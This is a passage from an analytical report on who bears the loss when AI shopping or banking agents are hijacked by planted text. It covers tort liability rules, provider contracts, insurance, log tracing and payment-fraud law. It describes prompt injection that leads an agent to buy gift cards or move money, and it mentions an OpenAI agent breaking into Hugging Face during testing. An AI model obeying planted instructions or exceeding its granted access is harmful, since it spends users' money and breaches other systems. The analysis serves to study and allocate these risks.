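| Vendor alone | $4.00 | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| Developer alone | $2.50 | $3.70 | $11.20 |
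| Both | $3.50 | $1.70 | $6.20 |

Either company can save money by stopping if both are acting, or by starting if neither is. The stable outcomes are therefore the two in which only one company acts, and each would prefer that the other do it. If the developer releases its model first and announces that payments are the vendor's responsibility, the vendor may end up acting, which is the better outcome in this example because its checks do more good. If the vendor commits first to not acting, users get the $11.20 outcome.

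### What Kornhauser and Revesz proved

The law professors Kornhauser and Revesz studied two firms that dump waste at the same site. They found that joint and several liability works well with a negligence rule if courts set due care correctly and every firm can pay its debts.

The same argument applies to Ana's case if careless companies pay for the losses that due care would have prevented. If only the developer is careless, it owes the whole $2 that training would have saved, so it spends the $1.20 on training instead. If only the vendor is careless, it owes $8, so it spends $3 on its own precaution instead. They won't both be careless, because together they would owe $18, while both precautions cost $4.20. However a court divided the $18, at least one company would owe more than its own precaution costs and would do better to take care. The only stable outcome is therefore for both companies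 to take care, which is also the cheapest outcome.

This argument fails under several liability. In the waste model, a careless firm then pays only its own share of the damage, and the victim can't recover the rest from a firm that was careful. A court that divides responsibility by fault wouldn't assign any to a careful vendor, but it might assign some to the thief, with much the same effect. If the thief is assigned 70 per cent, a developer that skips training owes only 30 per cent of $2, or 60 cents. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, argued that legislatures' efforts to limit joint and several liability should be judged partly on these effects.

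Strict liability has the sharing problem under either rule. Each firm in the waste model splits the cost of its damage with the other, so each dumps too much, just as the developer with a half share trains too little. Miceli and Segerson proposed in 1991 that each firm pay for all the damage it adds. In Ana's case, the vendor and the developer would each pay $1,000 for every hijack. Both would then take care, but the payments would total twice her loss. Letting her keep the extra $1,000 would give users a reason to fake hijacks, so the state would probably have to collect it as a fine.

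#### When one company's insolvency makes another careless

Joint and several liability looks less attractive when some of the companies have little money. A single $1,000 claim won't bankrupt any of them, but one planted text can reach thousands of agents in a day. Suppose the vendor and a toolmaker with no money are equally responsible for a mass attack, and both are strictly liable. The attack would cost users $10 million, or $2 million if the vendor had switched on spending limits by default.

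| Vendor's assets | Rule | Vendor pays without limits | Vendor pays with limits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Joint and several | $2 million | $2 million | $0 |
| $2 million | Several | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $20 million | Joint and several | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| $20 million | Several | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |

Under joint and several liability, the small vendor loses everything whatever it does, so it has no reason to set limits. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. Several liability would leave the small vendor with something to protect, and so a reason to set limits. For the larger vendor, joint and several liability gives the stronger incentive, which is the correct one because limits would save users $8 million. Kornhauser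 and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better when the responsible parties have limited money.

The domino effect arises only when precautions make a loss smaller. If a precaution only makes an attack less likely, joint and several liability never weakens the vendor's reason to take it, because the vendor has at least as much to lose as under several liability. Payment checks work partly by making attacks less likely, so the argument for several liability is weaker for hijacks than for waste, but it still applies to spending limits.

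#### Settling with one company

The efficiency result doesn't account for settlements, which is how most lawsuits end. Kornhauser and Revesz show that joint and several liability can make settlement harder. Suppose Ana has an even chance of beating each company and the two results are independent. She has a 75 per cent chance of beating at least one, and either could then be made to pay her full $1,000 loss, so her claim is worth $750. To settle for that amount, each company would have to offer $375. But if the developer settles for $375, the vendor has only an even chance of owing the remaining $625. The vendor then expects to pay about $313 if it goes to trial, so it won't match the developer's offer.

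If Ana's two claims had to succeed or fail together, the rule would encourage settlement, at least when lawsuits are cheap. Her claims are only partly linked. Whether the vendor ran checks has little to do with how the developer trained its model, but a ruling that the law doesn't compensate for stolen money would defeat both claims.

Ana also has to be careful about which settlements she accepts. Texas subtracts the dollar amount of a settlement from what she can recover, and a company that settles owes the others no contribution. A developer that settles early for $100 may therefore leave the vendor disputing a much larger amount.

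### What the providers' contracts say

Companies can use contracts to replace the law's division of the loss with their own, and the main providers shift most of it to the user. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, tell users of its agentic features, "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." Users must also set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider. They use third-party apps at their own risk, and should add only apps they "know and trust". That advice is of little help to Ana, because she can't inspect a tool.

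Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning things the software does on the user's behalf, and disclaim responsibility for third-party integrations. The user must also indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from those actions, so if the gift card shop sued Anthropic over the hijacked order, Anthropic could ask Ana to cover the cost. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require such an indemnity only from businesses.

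Both companies cap what they will pay. Anthropic's limit is the greater of six months' fees and $100, while OpenAI's is the greater of 12 months' fees for the service and $100. If Ana pays either company $20 a month, she can recover at most $120 of her $1,000 from Anthropic, or $240 from OpenAI. The caps apply only as far as local law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for Europe.

A cap on liability can remove the incentive to take precautions that strict liability creates. Suppose one company trains the model and sells Ana the agent, and its liability is capped at $240. At a 2 per cent annual risk, it expects to pay $4.80 per user if it takes no precautions. Training the model lowers its cost, including payouts, to $3.60. Adding payment checks would raise this to $4.68, so it leaves them out, and the total cost to society is $11.20. With a $120 cap, neither precaution saves the company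 money. Anthropic offers checks on its agents' actions anyway, so fear of lawsuits isn't its only motive.

OpenAI's terms also require arbitration unless the user opts out in time, and they prohibit class actions, so Ana couldn't join a group lawsuit the way UPMC's employees did. Ana can still take an individual claim to small claims court, which is much better suited to a $1,000 loss than to a dispute over how someone trained a model.

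#### Between the developer and the vendor

The vendor may recover less in contribution than the shares a court assigns to the other parties. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build products on its models, generally limit each side's liability to the previous 12 months' fees, even for negligence. They also exclude consequential damages, and Anthropic could argue that these include money the vendor paid to Ana. The terms indemnify these customers only against intellectual property claims. The output indemnity in OpenAI's service terms likewise concerns intellectual property.

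One clause might instead shift the loss from Anthropic to the vendor. As the business customer, the vendor must indemnify Anthropic against outside claims related to its "Inputs", which include anything it submits to the model. That arguably covers planted text, since the vendor's software passes tools' replies to the model. If Ana sued Anthropic and won $1,000, Anthropic could demand the whole sum from the vendor, because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. The vendor would answer that a thief wrote the text and that Anthropic's own carelessness caused the loss. The clause has exceptions for fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law and breach of the agreement, but doesn't list negligence.

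The Texas code expressly puts contractual indemnities ahead of its own division of the loss by fault. A large vendor can try to negotiate better terms, perhaps a promise that the developer will pay for hijacks above an agreed rate, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard form. This weakens the earlier argument that vendors who bear the loss will get developers to improve their training, since a vendor with no claim against the developer can respond only by switching models.

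### Insurance

Insurance could solve much of the insolvency problem, because a bankrupt vendor's insurer may still be able to pay Ana. It could also restore some of the incentive to prevent losses that a vendor lacks when it can't pay for them in full. If the developer has trained its model, expected losses per user are $2 for a vendor with payment checks and $10 for one without. An insurer that could tell the two apart would charge the second vendor about $8 more, so that vendor would save money by spending $3 on checks.

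*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, much as drivers must carry car insurance. It also notes that insurers would face a difficulty because many products depend on a few models, so one failure can affect all of them at once. A vendor with 50,000 users and both precautions would expect $100,000 of hijack losses in an average year, but a single text that hijacked every user's agent would cause $50 million in losses. An insurer would need large reserves to cover that and would charge for them.

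Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. Such policies mainly cover injury and property damage and wouldn't normally pay for stolen money, so the clauses would matter more to Ana if a hijacked agent turned off her heating and flooded her home. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability policies, which are more likely to cover a vendor whose mistake loses a customer money.

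Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy might not pay after a hijack. If tests before the sale showed that 1 per cent of attacks succeeded, an agent hijacked by 1 per cent of attacks has performed as expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, ties its cover for agents to an audit against its own security standard. This is closer to what Ana needs, if the audit includes attacks tailored to the product. Insurers have published too little about claims to show whether either approach reduces losses.

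### Logs and traceable agents

A right to contribution is useful only if the company that paid can prove what the others did. Ana's vendor would need the tool's exact reply, the version of the model that processed it, and a record of what the vendor's own payment check did. If the vendor deleted these records after a week, it might be unable to show that the developer's model was unusually easy to hijack.

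One practical argument for joint and several liability is that Ana can collect her whole loss from the vendor, leaving the vendor, which has the best records, to pursue the other companies. Under several liability, she may have to prove the responsibility of every company she wants to collect from. The vendor can also combine claims. If 5,000 users each lost $1,000 and a developer was 40 per cent responsible, each user's claim against the developer would be $400, too little to justify a lawsuit, but the vendor would have a $2 million claim, subject to its contract with the developer.

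Tracing is harder when an outsider sees the damage but doesn't know whose agent caused it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a website can record an agent's requests, and the company hosting the model has logs linked to a customer account, but neither can easily match its records with the other's. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. They identified the source only when they connected their investigations.

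The researchers propose placing a distinctive marker, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. An authorised investigator then asks the model's host to search a short period of its logs for the marker to find the agent's account. Someone trying to avoid detection could rewrite incoming text to remove an obvious code, so the researchers also build markers into information the agent needs for its task. In their tests, detection with simple codes was near-perfect when nobody was trying to evade them, and the subtler markers survived attempts to disguise them.

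The hostile text in Ana's case could also serve as a marker. If her vendor saved it, the developer could search for the same words and find other customers whose agents had read it. That would show how often the model followed the hostile instructions, which is good evidence for dividing the loss. It might not identify the thief, who can write a product listing without using a model. The search also works only if the host keeps logs and cooperates. If the vendor runs a downloaded model, the vendor's files may be the only evidence.

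## How payment fraud rules divide losses, and what happened to fraud

Payment law provides some of the best evidence on how loss rules change behaviour. Thieves have stolen through cards, cash machines and bank transfers for decades, and countries have divided the losses differently. In a few cases, somebody measured fraud before and after a rule changed.

### Cards and bank accounts in the United States

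If a thief uses Ana's credit card, federal law limits her loss to $50. Congress set that limit in 1970, and it now appears in Regulation Z, the federal rules on consumer credit. If the thief used only the card number, as in most online fraud, she owes nothing. If she disputes a charge, the card issuer has to prove that she authorised it. Visa and Mastercard also promise "zero liability" for most unauthorised purchases, so few people pay even the $50.

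Regulation E, which implements a 1978 statute, covers debit cards and electronic transfers. The customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports the theft. Suppose a thief steals Ana's debit card and takes $1,000. If she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, she loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, but beyond the first $50 she pays only for withdrawals that a prompt report would have prevented. If the thief took $800 in those two days and $200 afterwards, the delay raises her loss from $50 to $250. If her statement shows a stolen payment and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she bears, without limit, any later thefts that a report would have stopped.

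Carelessness doesn't raise these amounts. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, gives the example of a customer who writes her PIN on her debit card. That might be negligence under state law, but it doesn't change what she owes under Regulation E. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* adds that a bank can't use a contract to make her pay more.

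One reason to penalise delay but not carelessness is that delay is cheaper to prove. A bank can cheaply establish the date of a phone call, while an argument about how someone stored a PIN could cost more than the theft. Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin made a similar argument in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987). They wanted banks to bear most payment losses because banks can spread them over many customers and improve the technology. Customers would pay a small fixed amount, with no inquiry into fault.

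Regulation E's protection against unauthorised transfers has an exception for people who give someone else access to their account. If Ana gives a relative her card and PIN to withdraw $100, and the relative takes $1,000, the bank can treat the whole withdrawal as authorised. She is protected only after she tells the bank that the relative may no longer use the account. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), the exception doesn't cover someone who tricks her into revealing her account details, because she hasn't "furnished" access to that person. If the thief instead persuades her to send the money herself, Regulation E generally doesn't entitle her to a refund. The hijacking of an AI agent has something in common with both the relative's withdrawal and the thief's trick, because Ana gave the agent her card willingly but a third party's text caused the misuse.

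Nobody seems to have cleanly measured how the American caps affected fraud, since each applied to the whole country at once and card use was growing quickly. The card networks' decision to cut cardholders' liability below $50 is indirect evidence that full refunds don't make cardholders reckless, or at least that the extra business is worth more than the extra fraud.

### Business transfers

Businesses get less protection. Most of their bank transfers are covered by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every American state has enacted. If the bank and its customer agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a forged payment order. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief didn't get in through the customer's staff or anything else the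 customer controlled. If the procedure wasn't commercially reasonable, the bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment.

A court decides whether a bank's security procedure is commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks do. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a Maine builder's login details to transfer about $589,000 over several days. The bank's software gave the payments unusually high risk scores, but nobody at the bank was monitoring the scores. The bank also asked security questions for every payment over $1, which gave malicious software more chances to record the answers. A federal appeals court held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable.

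In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a company lost its case against its bank over a single $440,000 payment that a thief had sent to Cyprus. The company had earlier declined the bank's offer of a system that required two employees to approve each transfer. An agent vendor could reasonably want a business that refuses a sensible spending limit to bear its losses in the same way.

Article 4A gives both the bank and its customer a role in preventing fraud, but a dispute can require years of litigation and expert evidence about security software. That process might be tolerable for a six-figure transfer, but it would be useless for a dispute over Ana's $1,000. There also seems to be no good measure of whether the rule reduced fraud.

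### Cash machines and the burden of proof

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) and *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared how American and British banks handled disputed cash withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while British banks could insist that their systems were reliable and leave the customer to prove otherwise. Customers could hardly ever do so without access to the bank's records.

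Anderson reported that British banks became careless and eventually suffered waves of cash machine fraud. American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security. He argued that they spent the money more effectively because they had to pay when something went wrong. A bank that wins nearly every dispute can overlook basic mistakes. In one case he described, a programming error led a small institution to issue the same PIN to every customer.

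British customers who disputed withdrawals could be prosecuted as well as lose their money. John Munden, a police constable, complained in 1992 about withdrawals he said he hadn't made, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996, after his building society refused to let a defence expert examine its systems.

This comparison covers only a few countries, and their banking systems also differed in other ways. Anderson also acted as an expert for customers, including Munden. But the figures are probably biased against his conclusion, because a British bank that rejected a genuine complaint wouldn't have recorded any fraud. The lesson applies quite directly to agents, since the vendor holds the session records. If Ana has to prove that planted text caused the purchase, the vendor can reduce its liability by keeping poor logs.

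### Chip cards

In the United States, when criminals copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop, the bank that issued the card used to pay. On 1 October 2015, the card networks moved the loss to whichever side lacked chip technology. A shop without a chip reader had to pay if the bank had issued a chip card. The bank still paid if the shop had a reader but the card had no chip, and generally also if both sides had upgraded.

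The 2015 rule suits a precaution that requires two parties, since a chip and a reader only work together. Unlike a 50:50 split, the rule put the whole loss on the side that lacked the technology. It was also easy to apply because the payment record usually showed which side had it.

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers was 87 per cent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. That comparison leaves out shops that hadn't upgraded, and those that had might have been better run anyway, but a fall that large is hard to explain without the chips.

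Criminals moved to online fraud, which chips don't prevent. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total card fraud increased, although some of that would have happened anyway as people bought more online. Britain adopted chips about a decade earlier and shows the same pattern. According to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026), fraud without the physical card accounted for £423.5 million, or 71 per cent, of British card fraud losses in 2025.

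A rule for hijacked agents that covered only card payments could similarly push thieves towards bank transfers, cryptocurrency or private files.

### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

In the cases so far, somebody other than the customer made the payment. In what the British call authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal persuades the customer to make the payment herself, for example by advertising a car that doesn't exist. Many banks used to refund victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed the code returned 68 per cent of the money their customers lost, compared with 17 per cent for firms that hadn't.

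Refunds became compulsory in October 2024 for individuals, very small businesses and charities. The victim's payment firm normally has five business days to refund her. It then recovers half from the firm that received the money, which previously paid little or nothing even though it had given the thief an account. The compulsory refund is capped at £85,000, and the victim's firm can deduct up to £100. A victim can lose the refund if she was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring specific warnings, but neither this exception nor the deduction applies if she was too vulnerable to protect herself from the scam. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

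If Ana lived in Britain and fell for a £1,000 scam, she would therefore get back at least £900, half from each firm. Comparing this with average refunds in 2023 shows roughly how the incentives changed.

| Firm | Average cost of a £1,000 scam in 2023 | Cost now, for an eligible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sending firm that had signed the code | £680 | £450 |
| Sending firm that hadn't signed | £170 | £450 |
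| Receiving firm | About £0 | £450 |

On these figures, the rule gave receiving firms and sending firms outside the code a strong new incentive to prevent fraud. It may have weakened that incentive for the sending firms that had been most generous, though they also receive stolen money and now have to pay when they do.

#### What the official evaluation found

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which covers the rule's first year. Scams over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, were worth about 21 per cent less per month than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Victims got back 65 per cent of their losses, up from 54 per cent, though that figure includes scams the rule doesn't cover. For eligible claims, the PSR (2026) puts the refund rate at 88 per cent, or £316 million, over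 the first 18 months.

The rule took effect nationwide at once, so there was no comparison group. The evaluators instead checked whether fraud fell most where the new incentives were strongest. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. Firms outside the old code tended to have the highest rates.

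Part of this pattern could be chance, because firms with an unusually bad year often improve in the next one. But the interviews support the evaluators' explanation. One firm outside the code said its potential refund bill had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm introduced new detection models and started holding risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

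The evaluation can also be used to roughly estimate Calabresi's sum of losses and prevention costs. The sum excludes refunds because they only move a loss from one party to another.

| Change since 2023 | £ million per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in the scams measured | +73 |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | +18 |
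| Rise in scams involving payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |

The second total is close to zero. Frontier Economics considers it too low because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That seems plausible but can't be checked. Losses on payments abroad nearly tripled, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although that rise began before the rule was final.

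#### Why the banks report more fraud

The banks' own figures show that APP fraud losses rose 19 per cent to £576.4 million in 2025, according to Seers, reporting for Reuters in June 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses in the first half of 2026 were 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, and cases were up 25 per cent. The trade association UK Finance (2026) said in response to the evaluation that reimbursement "is not stopping fraud".

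Much of the disagreement arises because UK Finance dates a scam by when the firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim made the payment. Victims may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many of the claims closed in 2025 were for payments that predated the rule. UK Finance also includes payments abroad and losses by larger businesses.

That explanation fits 2026 less well, because about 69 per cent of the cases in the first half were purchase scams, which people tend to discover when the goods don't arrive. Frontier Economics found that the number of scam payments was already rising again in spring and summer 2025, mostly among lower-value scams. In the PSR's narrower data, however, eligible claims were 6 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025. The rule probably reduced the value of the scams it covers,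 but it is much less certain that the fall has lasted or that fraud as a whole went down.

Banks also complain that they pay for scams that start elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58 per cent of cases began on online platforms, which don't have to contribute to refunds. UK Finance wants marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment. The regulator plans to collect data every year on the platforms that fraudsters use, and its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027.

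### Whether refunds make people careless

Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a loss makes people take less care to avoid it. Someone who expects a refund might send money to a stranger more readily, or falsely claim to have been scammed and keep the goods they bought.

The British data contain little sign of careless customers or made-up claims. Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims for lack of care during the first 18 months, and 2 per cent in early 2026. According to the evaluation, firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value because the customer had made up the scam.

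Low rejection rates don't prove that customers are careful, though, because the rates partly reflect each firm's policy. One firm's rejection rate was over 25 per cent, while some firms never used the exception. Firms told Frontier Economics that the caution standard was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected more invented claims than they could prove.

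In a January 2025 survey, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the refund policy. People can't become less careful because of a policy they don't know about, so the first year was a weak test of moral hazard. The recent rise in purchase scams could be a result of moral hazard, since these are ordinary purchases with an average loss of about £690. It could equally come from thieves moving to smaller scams that attract less attention from banks. If the rise continues as more people learn about the policy, the moral hazard objection will deserve more weight.

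The objection is weaker for a hijacked agent, because Ana never sees the text that takes over her agent, whereas a scam victim speaks to the thief and decides to pay. A dishonest user could still buy gift cards and blame the agent to get a refund, so a refund rule for agents would need good session records and perhaps a small deduction like Britain's £100.

### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

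Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets an order for who pays when a phishing scam gets a customer to enter login details on a fake website. The bank must, among other duties, send alerts in real time and impose a 12-hour wait before a newly activated security token can authorise risky actions. If the bank fails in any of its duties under the framework, it pays the whole loss. If the bank meets its duties but the telecoms company fails in one of its own, such as blocking texts from unauthorised senders, the telecoms company pays. If both meet their duties, the customer bears the loss.

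This avoids the weak incentives of a 50:50 split. The bank pays in full for its own lapse, whatever the telecoms company did, so it has good reason to meet its duties. The telecoms company can therefore expect the bank to have complied, which would leave the telecoms company next in line to pay. But neither company gains anything under the framework by doing more than the listed duties require, and a customer can bear the whole loss from an attack those duties don't cover.

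The framework also excludes victims who knowingly sent the money, whereas Britain's rule protects them. Singapore's police reported that losses from all scams fell by about 13 per cent in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million. The framework does not cover most of those losses, so the decline is weak evidence of whether it works.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. It lets the government require banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of about A$50 million or more for serious failures. Victims don't get an automatic refund. They have to show that a company broke its duties, and several companies may have to share the compensation. This gives platforms a reason to act that British law mostly doesn't, but victims may have to work out whether the bank, the telecoms company or the platform was at fault.

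The new duties are too recent to have produced useful results. But Australians' reported scam losses fell by about 26 per cent in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, before the new law passed and without compulsory refunds. Banks and governments were taking other measures against scams at the time, so Britain's improvement might also have had causes other than its refund rule.

#### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

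Under existing EU law, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 after losing a card, or the whole loss if she was grossly negligent. Someone tricked into making a payment has had little protection.

The planned Payment Services Regulation would change part of this. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that a payment will count as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or alters it. Customers who pay someone pretending to be from their bank will also get a full refund if they report the fraud to the police and tell the bank. This refund right is much narrower than the British rule, which also covers fake sellers and investments.

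Payment firms must let customers set spending limits, and will be liable for fraud if they haven't used certain preventive tools, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. Large platforms and search engines may carry financial services advertisements only from authorised firms.

Online platforms may also have to repay a bank that has refunded a victim. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms* explains that this applies if someone told the platform about the fraudulent content and the platform didn't remove it. The victim doesn't have to sue, because the bank refunds her first and then claims the money from the platform. A similar rule for agents could require the vendor to refund Ana and let it recover the money from a marketplace that had ignored a report about the hostile tool. If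 nobody had reported the tool, the vendor couldn't recover the money under this rule.

The regulation isn't yet in force. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and a European Parliament committee approved the text in May 2026 (MLex, *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Under the EU's usual procedure, the text then returns to Parliament for a second reading.

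### Where agents differ from banks

These rules work partly because banks are easy to identify and regulate, whereas no regulator can make an anonymous toolmaker join a refund scheme. The evaluators needed data from only 23 firms to cover 95 per cent of Britain's payments market. Each firm can lose its licence, and all of them must follow the same payment system's rules, so a sending bank can identify the receiving bank and charge it half the refund.

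Banks also have to hold capital against losses, but a small agent vendor might have very little. At $20 a month, Ana pays $240 a year, so one $1,000 refund would use up more than four years of her fees. On the earlier figures, refunds across all users would take about 8 per cent of revenue without payment checks. With checks, the refunds and the checks together would take about 3 per cent. For comparison, refund costs at the worst-affected British firm in the evaluation rose by 2.6 per cent of revenue. A vendor could probably bear the average cost of refunds, but perhaps not the cost of a mass attack.

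A bank can hold a suspicious payment or freeze the account that received it. The vendor can stop its own agent from ordering gift cards, but once the order is placed, the vendor has no power over the seller or the recipient's account. Even banks recover little by that stage. In the first year of the British rule, sending firms recovered only 16 per cent of the value of eligible claims. If the agent leaks a private file, no one can take it back, and there may be no obvious sum to refund.

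But the vendor's job is easier than a bank's in one respect. British banks told the evaluators that their staff often have to talk to scam victims to "break the spell", because the victims believe the thief and want the payment to go through. Ana wanted headphones, so a clear question about the gift cards should be enough to stop the purchase.

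## What banks, card networks and regulators now say about agents

Most payment rules date from before anyone could give software a bank login. In the autumn of 2026, large American banks began to set their own rules for agents, first barring outside agents from moving money. Several then changed their terms so that the customer bears the loss if an agent gets into the account anyway.

### The October blocks

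JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab announced within one week in October that outside agents can't move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised services can still read balances. Schwab was blocking Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the banks gave different reasons. JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Citi said it was protecting customers' accounts and information. Bank of America said its limits would stay until it had worked out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

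The blocks don't keep every agent out. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected agents they had never vetted, which often got in because a customer had handed over a username and password.

#### Safety or cheap deposits

A less flattering explanation is that agents could reduce banks' profits. American checking accounts pay 0.1 per cent on average, and an agent could automatically move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3 and 5 per cent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Albu cites an estimate from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3 per cent on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

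A customer with $10,000 in a checking account would gain $320 to $490 a year from the move. If she faced the 2 per cent annual risk of a hijack assumed for Ana, and a hijack emptied the account, her expected loss would be $200 a year. On those figures, blocking the agent would cost her more than it saved, although she could also move the money herself in ten minutes.

A bank might block outside agents because it expects to refund hijacked customers or because it wants to keep low-interest deposits, so the blocks alone don't show its motive. JPMorgan is building its own tool for sweeping customers' cash, which suggests that it doesn't object to automatic transfers themselves. But regulators, who don't profit from low-interest deposits, privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu. If banks still block outside agents once they have liability rules and reliable approval screens, keeping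 deposits will look like the real reason.

### The November terms

In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer gives an agent her login anyway, Citi will consider whatever the agent does "as authorized by You", even if it conflicts with her instructions. She is responsible for unintended actions and for actions beyond the authority she gave, and a hijack would fit either description.

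Under the same section, if the login leaks from the agent to someone else, Citi treats that person's actions as authorised too. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides.

PNC and Citizens made similar changes, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank states in its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), that requests that arrive through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". It can also block particular tools.

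Wells Fargo already had a comparable rule for human delegates. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer who appoints a delegate authorises all of the delegate's transactions, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits that result. The delegate's authority lasts until the customer has told the bank to end it and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act.

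The November summary also refers to the customer's responsibilities for managing an AI tool's access. If those include proving that she has revoked that access, Wells Fargo is asking for more than federal Regulation E, which requires only that she notify the bank. Revocation could be hard to prove, since she can change her password but can't show that a vendor has deleted its copy.

### Whether Regulation E protects a customer who shared her login

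These terms concern online banking logins, not a card stored with a shopping agent. Suppose instead that Ana gives her agent the login to her checking account, and the planted text makes the agent transfer $1,000 to the stranger.

Regulation E limits Ana's loss if the transfer was unauthorised, meaning that someone else initiated it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. The main exception covers transfers made by a person to whom she "furnished" the means of access, which Wells Fargo defines to include a username and password. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, has warned that because of this exception the limit may not apply when agents are involved.

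Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so someone else must have initiated the transfer, and there are three candidates.

| Who initiated the transfer | The argument | Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The agent is her tool, so its acts are hers | $1,000 |
| The agent vendor | She furnished her login to the vendor | $1,000, unless she had already told the bank to stop |
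| The thief | His text caused the transfer, and she gave him nothing | At most $50 if she reports it promptly |

#### Has she furnished access?

If the agent runs on the vendor's computers, Ana has given her login to a company, and the bank can fairly argue that she furnished it. The vendor would then be like a relative who borrows her card and takes more than she allowed.

The argument is much weaker for an agent such as OpenClaw that runs on the user's own machine. Typing a password into it is more like saving the password in a browser, since no other person or organisation has to receive it. The bank would then have to rely on the argument that the agent is Ana's tool.

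#### Is the thief a separate unauthorised person?

Ana would reply that the thief initiated the transfer by making the agent send it. The official commentary on Regulation E gives her some support, because under it the person who physically starts a transfer doesn't always count as the one who initiated it. If a robber forces a customer to withdraw cash from an ATM, the withdrawal is unauthorised even though the customer pressed the buttons.

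The bank could offer a different comparison. If Ana gave her brother her login and a swindler tricked him into sending $1,000, Regulation E probably wouldn't protect her, because she had given him access and he initiated the transfer. A vendor whose agent acts on planted text is in much the same position as the brother.

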